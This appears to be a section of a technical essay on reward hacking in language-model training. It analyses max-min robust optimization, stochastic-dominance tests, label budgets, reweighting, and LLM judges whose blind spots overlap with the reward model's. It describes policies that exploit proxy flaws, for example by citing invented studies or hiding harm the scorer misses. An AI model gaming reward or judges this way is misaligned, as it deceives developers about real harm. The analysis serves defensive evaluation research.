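Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, use a method they call max-min, which trains a policy to maximize its average reward under the worst reward function compatible with the proxy. The compatible functions are those that have correlation r with the proxy under the reference policy, together with a fixed mean and variance.

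The worst case has an exact formula. Let G be the gain in average proxy score, measured in standard deviations. The worst possible change in average true reward, also in standard deviations, is

r·G − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − G²).

This is because the rescaled true reward equals r times the rescaled score plus a remainder that is uncorrelated with the score. The first part contributes r·G. In the worst case, the remainder is lowest where the new policy has gained probability that the score does not explain, and χ² − G² measures the size of this unexplained shift.

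In the exploit example, this formula guarantees a rise of 0.154 in the average of V at n = 2. The actual rise is 0.158, and Theorem 5.1 guarantees only 0.114. At n = 10, the formula guarantees 0.230, compared with 0.212 from Theorem 5.1. However, it applies only to the average, and it doesn't show that any more policies are improvements than Theorem 5.1 does, because both bounds are positive under the same condition, G > √((1 − r²)·χ²).

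Liu and colleagues compared max-min with ORPO in the same environments. They rescaled rewards so that the reference policy scores 0.

| Setting | True reward, ORPO | True reward, max-min | Worst case, ORPO | Worst case, max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 16.9 | 12.7 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | −1.0 | 1.3 | −5,310,000 | −63 |
| Glucose | 6,000 | 6,300 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Tomato watering | 6.3 | 4.6 | −1.5 | −1.4 |
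| Language model | 8.3 | 5.4 | −1.8 | −0.1 |

Max-min has a better worst case than ORPO in every row, often by orders of magnitude, but a lower true reward in three of the five. All the worst-case values are below 0, so the correlation assumption does not guarantee that any of these policies is better than the reference. The figures also leave out situations that the reference policy never reached. The assumption does not limit the true reward there, so any visit could be arbitrarily bad. Part of max-min's advantage came from better estimates of the density ratio, which led its policy to spend less time in such situations.

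A variant assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and following distance in traffic, which shrinks the set of possible rewards. When the features were only those in the proxy, the worst case rose to +0.20 in traffic and +0.65 in the pandemic simulation. With the features of the true reward instead, the worst cases fell to −0.12 and −0.17, so improvement was no longer guaranteed once the true reward could depend on something the proxy had left out.

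The method depends strongly on r, which the developer has to supply. Liu and colleagues trained max-min policies with nine values of r, from 0.1 to 0.9, in each of four environments. By my count of their figures, 23 of the 36 settings gave a lower true reward than the reference policy. They picked r by the worst-case return, which does not require the true reward, and the policies trained with those values improved on the reference. They also suggest labeling some reference outputs, computing a confidence interval for r and using its lower end. That would help with ordinary sampling error, but not with exploits too rare to appear among the labeled outputs.

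### What dominance adds at a fixed distance

If a developer has already limited how far the policy may move, also requiring dominance on the score rules out policies that raise the average score but produce low scores more often than the reference policy. Exact tilting and quantilizers never do this, so the requirement does not affect them. An agent in an uncertain environment can, as the gambling agent described earlier did. Its density ratio was only 1.05, so even a tight limit on C would not have excluded it.

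The benefit for true outcomes depends on how much of the harm gets a low score. Dominance prevents the share of outputs scoring t or lower from growing at all. Harm that scores above t can still grow by a factor of C. The total probability of harm is therefore at most

min(C · P_ref(harm with U ≤ t), P_ref(U ≤ t)) + C · P_ref(harm with U > t).

Suppose C = 5 and 5% of the reference policy's outputs are harmful. Closeness alone then limits the new policy's harmful outputs to 25%. Requiring dominance as well gives the following limits.

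| Low-scoring harm | Harm the scorer misses | Harmless outputs with low scores | Limit on harm with dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 1% | none | 9% |
| 4% | 1% | 6% | 15% |
| 1% | 4% | none | 21% |
| none | 5% | none | 25% |

In the first row, dominance removes most of the harm that closeness would allow. In the second, the new policy could replace harmless low-scoring outputs with harmful ones without changing the distribution of scores. In the last, the scorer detects none of the harm, so dominance adds no protection. All of the benefit comes from the dominance condition at the single threshold t. A developer could get the same limits by capping the share of outputs that score t or lower, with no requirement at the top of the scale, where exploits are most likely.

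## How dominance on true outcomes can be checked

The limits in the last table depend on how much of the harm gets a low score, and a developer can learn that only by paying people to label the true outcome V for some outputs. The number of labels needed to support a claim of dominance on V depends on which part of the distribution the claim covers and on how optimization produced the new policy.

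### A confidence level for the learned cost

High-Confidence RLHF (HC-RLHF), the method in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, shows how far statistics can go without such labels. It splits the prompts into two sets and trains a candidate policy on one of them, under a deliberately pessimistic limit on average learned cost. It then runs the candidate on the other set (4,000 prompts in the experiments), scores the responses with the cost model and computes

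upper bound = mean cost + t · s/√m.

Here s is the standard deviation of the costs, m is the number of prompts, and t comes from Student's t distribution and is about 1.28 for 90% confidence. If the bound is within the limit, the method returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the developer can keep the original model. The paper proves that the probability of returning a policy whose expected learned cost exceeds the limit is at most δ, which the researchers set to 0.1. The proof assumes that the sample mean is normally distributed, which is nearly true for large samples, and that the mix of prompts stays the same after deployment.

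In 30 trials, the method never returned a policy that exceeded the limit on a large held-out set. This rules out a failure rate above about 10% at 95% confidence, so the result fits the theorem. But both the theorem and the trials define a safe policy by its average learned cost.

Suppose 90% of a policy's responses are harmless and have a learned cost of −2. The other 10% are harmful, but the cost model misses the harm and gives them a cost of −6. The average learned cost is −2.4, and the upper bound with 4,000 prompts is −2.38, so the policy passes a limit of 0. With 400,000 prompts, the bound is −2.398. The larger sample reduces the sampling error, which was already small, but not the scoring error. If harmful responses became more common, the average would fall and the policy would pass more easily. Testing every quantile of learned cost would have the same weakness.

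Even the limit of 0 is hard to interpret because HC-RLHF, unlike Safe RLHF, trains its cost model only on comparisons. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, since adding 3 to every cost would leave every comparison unchanged but make this policy fail.

The HC-RLHF paper also used GPT-4o-mini to compare responses to 100 test prompts. GPT-4o-mini judged the paper's Llama model less harmful than the starting model on 85 prompts and more harmful on 7. This comparison is evidence about scoring error because GPT-4o-mini had no part in training. But a kind of harm that occurred in 1% of responses would probably have appeared at most once in 100 responses.

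### The price of direct labels

The most direct check is to draw outputs from both policies, have people label them without knowing which policy wrote which, and compare the two distributions of V. With n labeled outputs from a policy, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality limits the error of the estimated distribution function at all thresholds at once. With 95% confidence, the true curve lies everywhere within

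√(ln(2/0.05) / (2n))

of the estimate, which is ±0.043 for n = 1,000.

With 1,000 labels per policy, the confidence band extends 4.3 percentage points either side of the measured share. That is precise enough for the middle of the distribution. If 50% of the reference policy's outputs and 35% of the new policy's fall below some threshold, 1,000 labels per policy are enough to show the difference. At the bottom of the distribution, the band is nearly useless. If 1% of the labeled outputs are dangerous, the true share could be anything from almost zero to 5.3%. Narrowing the band to half a percentage point either side would take about 74,000 labels per policy.

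A developer can do better by naming one bad outcome in advance and comparing only how often it occurs under each policy. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 2% at the usual 5% significance level, the developer needs about 2,300 labels per policy. Detecting a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% takes about 23,500, and detecting a rise from one in a million to two in a million takes about 23.5 million.

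In the example with one exploit in a hundred, it takes 47 labels per policy to detect that best-of-2 improves the average of V, but about 2,350 to detect that it nearly doubles the share of exploits. A sample of 47 best-of-2 outputs would contain at most one exploit about three times in four. The tails are the main reason to ask for dominance instead of a better average, but they are also the part of dominance that takes the most labels to verify.

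### Why passing a dominance test proves little

Many statistical tests use dominance as the starting assumption and reject it only if the data provide enough evidence against it. A small study will usually provide too little, even when dominance fails. Álvarez-Esteban, del Barrio and colleagues (2016), in *Models for the assessment of treatment improvement*, call it "simply wrong" to treat such a result as a guarantee of dominance. Davidson and Duclos (2008), in *Testing for Restricted Stochastic Dominance*, instead start by assuming that dominance fails and test whether the data rule this out.

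For continuous outcomes, no sample can establish dominance over the whole range. Suppose the new policy looks better at every threshold in the sample. The worst output must then come from the reference policy. The estimated share of outputs at or below that value is 1/N for the reference policy, where N is its sample size, and 0 for the new one. The t statistic for this difference is about 1 whatever N is, but significance at the 5% level requires 1.645. Dominance needs convincing evidence at every threshold, so failing at this one blocks the claim. A larger sample only moves the problem to a lower threshold.

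Davidson and Duclos therefore recommend claiming dominance only over a restricted range. When the samples are equally large and none of the new policy's outputs fall below a threshold, the range can begin there only if at least five of the reference policy's outputs fall below it. If both policies were equally likely to produce such outputs, all five would come from the reference policy by chance only one time in 32.

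Grading outcomes on a scale with only a few grades avoids the problem. If physicians grade clinical notes on a five-point scale, checking dominance takes four comparisons, one for the share of notes at or below each grade except the highest. The developer must decide which notes belong in the lowest grade, and differences within that grade no longer count. Davidson and Duclos defend this kind of choice by analogy to poverty research, where everyone below a survival income may count as equally deprived. But if harmful and lethal notes both fell in the lowest grade, the comparisons would not show that a policy had replaced harmful notes with lethal ones.

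Other tests tolerate small violations. Álvarez-Esteban and colleagues measure the share of quantiles at which the new distribution is worse. They also describe Leshno and Levy's index, which divides the area where the new distribution is worse by the total area between the two curves. *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* (2023) tests a related condition called almost stochastic dominance, and assumes that it does not hold unless the data show otherwise.

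Data can establish these relaxed conditions, but the conditions can hold despite the kind of failure that matters most here. In the exploit example, best-of-2 is worse at only 1% of quantiles, and those quantiles account for about 0.03% of the area between the curves. Best-of-2 would pass with a 5% tolerance on either measure, even though it doubles the share of worthless outputs.

### Reweighting labels from the reference policy

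A cheaper check is available for best-of-n and exact tilting. Both change how often outputs with a given score appear but, for a given prompt, not what those outputs are like. A developer can therefore label the reference policy's outputs and calculate what the optimized policy would do. If output i has value V_i and weight w_i, the estimated share of the new policy's outputs with value t or lower is

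Σ w_i · 1[V_i ≤ t] / Σ w_i,

where 1[V_i ≤ t] is 1 if the value is at or below t and 0 otherwise. For best-of-n with continuous scores, the weight is n·F(U)^(n−1), where F(U) is the share of reference outputs for the same prompt that score U or lower. For tilting, it is exp(U/β)/Z. Estimating F and Z requires many scores per prompt but no labels. The same labels serve for every n and every β, so a developer can see how much optimization dominance on V survives before deploying anything.

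Reweighting makes the estimate less precise, because a few labels get most of the weight. For best-of-n, labels on randomly chosen reference outputs are worth (2n − 1)/n² as many labels on the new policy's own outputs. This fraction is 75% at n = 2, 12% at n = 16 and 3% at n = 64, so 1,000 labels at n = 16 are worth about 120. For any policy, the fraction is 1/(1 + χ²), where χ² is the policy's chi-squared divergence from the reference policy. Under tilting, if scores are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the fraction is e^(−σ²/β²), which is 37% at β = σ and 1.8% at β = σ/2.

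The developer can recover most of this loss by choosing which outputs to label. Best-of-16 returns an output from the top sixteenth of the reference policy's scores 64% of the time, and one from the top three sixteenths 96% of the time. The developer can therefore score a large pool of outputs, spend most of the labels on the top 1/n, and divide each weight by that output's chance of being labeled. In the exploit example, 100 randomly chosen reference outputs may well contain no exploit, but exploits make up 16% of the top sixteenth, so 100 labels there would almost certainly reveal several. The developer still needs a smaller random sample over the whole range to measure how often the reference policy itself goes wrong.

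Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, use the same idea to predict the average of V. Their Theorem 2 is the covariance formula that Shapira and colleagues applied to sycophancy, with V as the measured quantity. For a given prompt, tilting changes the average of V by Cov_ref(V, exp(U/β)/Z). Their new contribution is to use this formula as an estimator. They suggest scoring reference outputs with several candidate reward models and a trusted measure of V, then choosing the reward model with the largest predicted gain, without training a policy on any of them. The formula also works for the 0-or-1 quantity 1[V ≤ t], so a developer can compare the reward models at each threshold t as well.

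They tested the estimator on summarization and safety tasks, using the same reward model for U and V. Its estimates usually stabilized with fewer than 1,000 outputs per prompt, but more slowly at small β, as expected from the shrinking fraction above. A reward model can easily score 1,000 outputs per prompt, but people can't, so human labels would have to cover many prompts with only a few outputs each.

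### Outputs missing from the reference sample

Reweighting by score is less reliable for trained policies. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that best-of-n came close to the highest reward possible at each KL divergence, while policies trained with three common algorithms (PPO, GRPO and DPO) fell well short of it. Exact tilting reaches that maximum, so the trained policies are not exact tilts of the reference policy, and a forecast that assumes they are could be wrong.

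A developer could instead weight each reference output by its actual density ratio, π(y)/π_ref(y). This accounts for a policy that favors some outputs over others with the same score, but reweighting cannot add outputs missing from the sample. In the earlier example, the policy learned to cite invented studies in 40% of its answers, which the reference policy almost never did. The reweighted labels would describe the other 60% of answers and leave out the failures.

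A low average density ratio can warn of this problem. The ratios average 1 over all the reference policy's outputs, but in this sample the average would be about 0.6, because 40% of the new policy's probability is on outputs missing from the sample. For long outputs, the ratios vary so much that the average may be too noisy to show the difference.

Such a policy needs labels on its own outputs. It makes sense to label those with the highest density ratios first, because the reward model has probably seen few outputs like them and labels on reference outputs provide little information about them.

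### A language model as the judge

Because human labels are expensive, developers often use another language model as the judge, as in RAD's evaluation on HarmBench. Such a judge helps only if its errors differ from the proxy's. In the missed-harm example, tilting at 1/β = 3 reduced the harm the reward model detects from 4.0% to 0.9% of outputs, but increased the harm it misses from 1.0% to 4.5%. Suppose two judges never flag an acceptable output but differ in which harmful outputs they catch.

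| | Reference policy | Tilted policy |
|---|---|---|
| True harm | 5.0% | 5.4% |
| Flagged by a judge that catches 90% of both kinds | 4.5% | 4.9% |
| Flagged by a judge that catches 90% of detected harm but 30% of missed harm | 3.9% | 2.2% |

The judge in the last row shares much of the reward model's blind spot. Its labels show harm falling by almost half when harm has actually risen, even though they match the true labels on 98.9% of the reference policy's outputs. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, explain why a judge with high agreement can still get such a comparison wrong. If a judge agrees with the truth on a share r of outputs, its estimate of a policy's success rate can be off by up to 1 − r in either direction. Without further assumptions, it can reliably rank two policies only if their true rates differ by more than 2(1 − r).

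Actual judges share many errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked language models which of two responses was better and compared their answers with trusted labels. Ten judges, built from five open-weight models with two prompts each, had an average error correlation ρ of 0.21. Under the standard formula n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), they were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges, and adding more judges with the same correlation would never bring the equivalent number above five. Three leading models from different companies were more accurate (91–93%), but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so they were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. On pairs from a safety dataset, the three models had an average accuracy of 71% and an error correlation of 0.60.

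Choosing a judge from another company is not enough to make its errors independent. The correlation between the errors of leading models and those of open-weight models was only 0.07 on the general benchmark, so a difference in capability may matter more. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that errors were more strongly correlated among models with the same developer or base architecture, which is a reason to build the judge and the reward model from different bases. These studies compare judges with each other, but a developer needs to know how a judge's errors relate to the reward model's on the optimized policy's outputs. Measuring that requires human labels.

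A small random sample of human labels can also correct for the judge's bias. *Prediction-powered inference*, which Dorner and colleagues analyze, takes the judge's average verdict over many outputs and adds the average of the human verdict minus the judge's verdict on the labeled outputs. The resulting estimate is right on average however biased the judge is, provided the human labels are accurate.

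The correction must use labels from each policy. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that applying one set of judge error rates to two models can reverse the sign of the estimated difference between them, with apparent confidence. The judge with the blind spot catches 78% of the reference policy's harm but only 40% of the tilted policy's. A developer who assumed 78% for both would adjust the tilted policy's measured harm rate from 2.2% to 2.8% and wrongly conclude that harm had fallen from 5.0%. Real judges can vary this much. Fiedler scored one judge on biology questions by its sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0 for a judge that guesses and 1 for a perfect one. The score was 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on another's.

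Even with unlimited judge verdicts, the correction reduces the number of human labels needed by only a fraction ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones. For the judge with the blind spot, the reduction is 39% on the tilted policy's outputs. Dorner and colleagues prove that the reduction is at most half when the judge is no more accurate at the task than the model it evaluates. Newly trained models are often at least as accurate as the judge.

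A judge also loses its independence once developers optimize against it, even if they never train on its verdicts. A developer who trains 20 versions of a policy and keeps the one the judge rates safest is doing best-of-20 selection on the judge's score, which favors versions whose failures the judge misses.

HC-RLHF's separate test set guards against this kind of selection among prompts, but only if the developer doesn't keep trying new candidates on it until one passes. If ten unsafe candidates each independently had a 10% chance of passing, at least one would pass about 65% of the time. The developer should therefore choose the policy without using the final check's judge or human labels.
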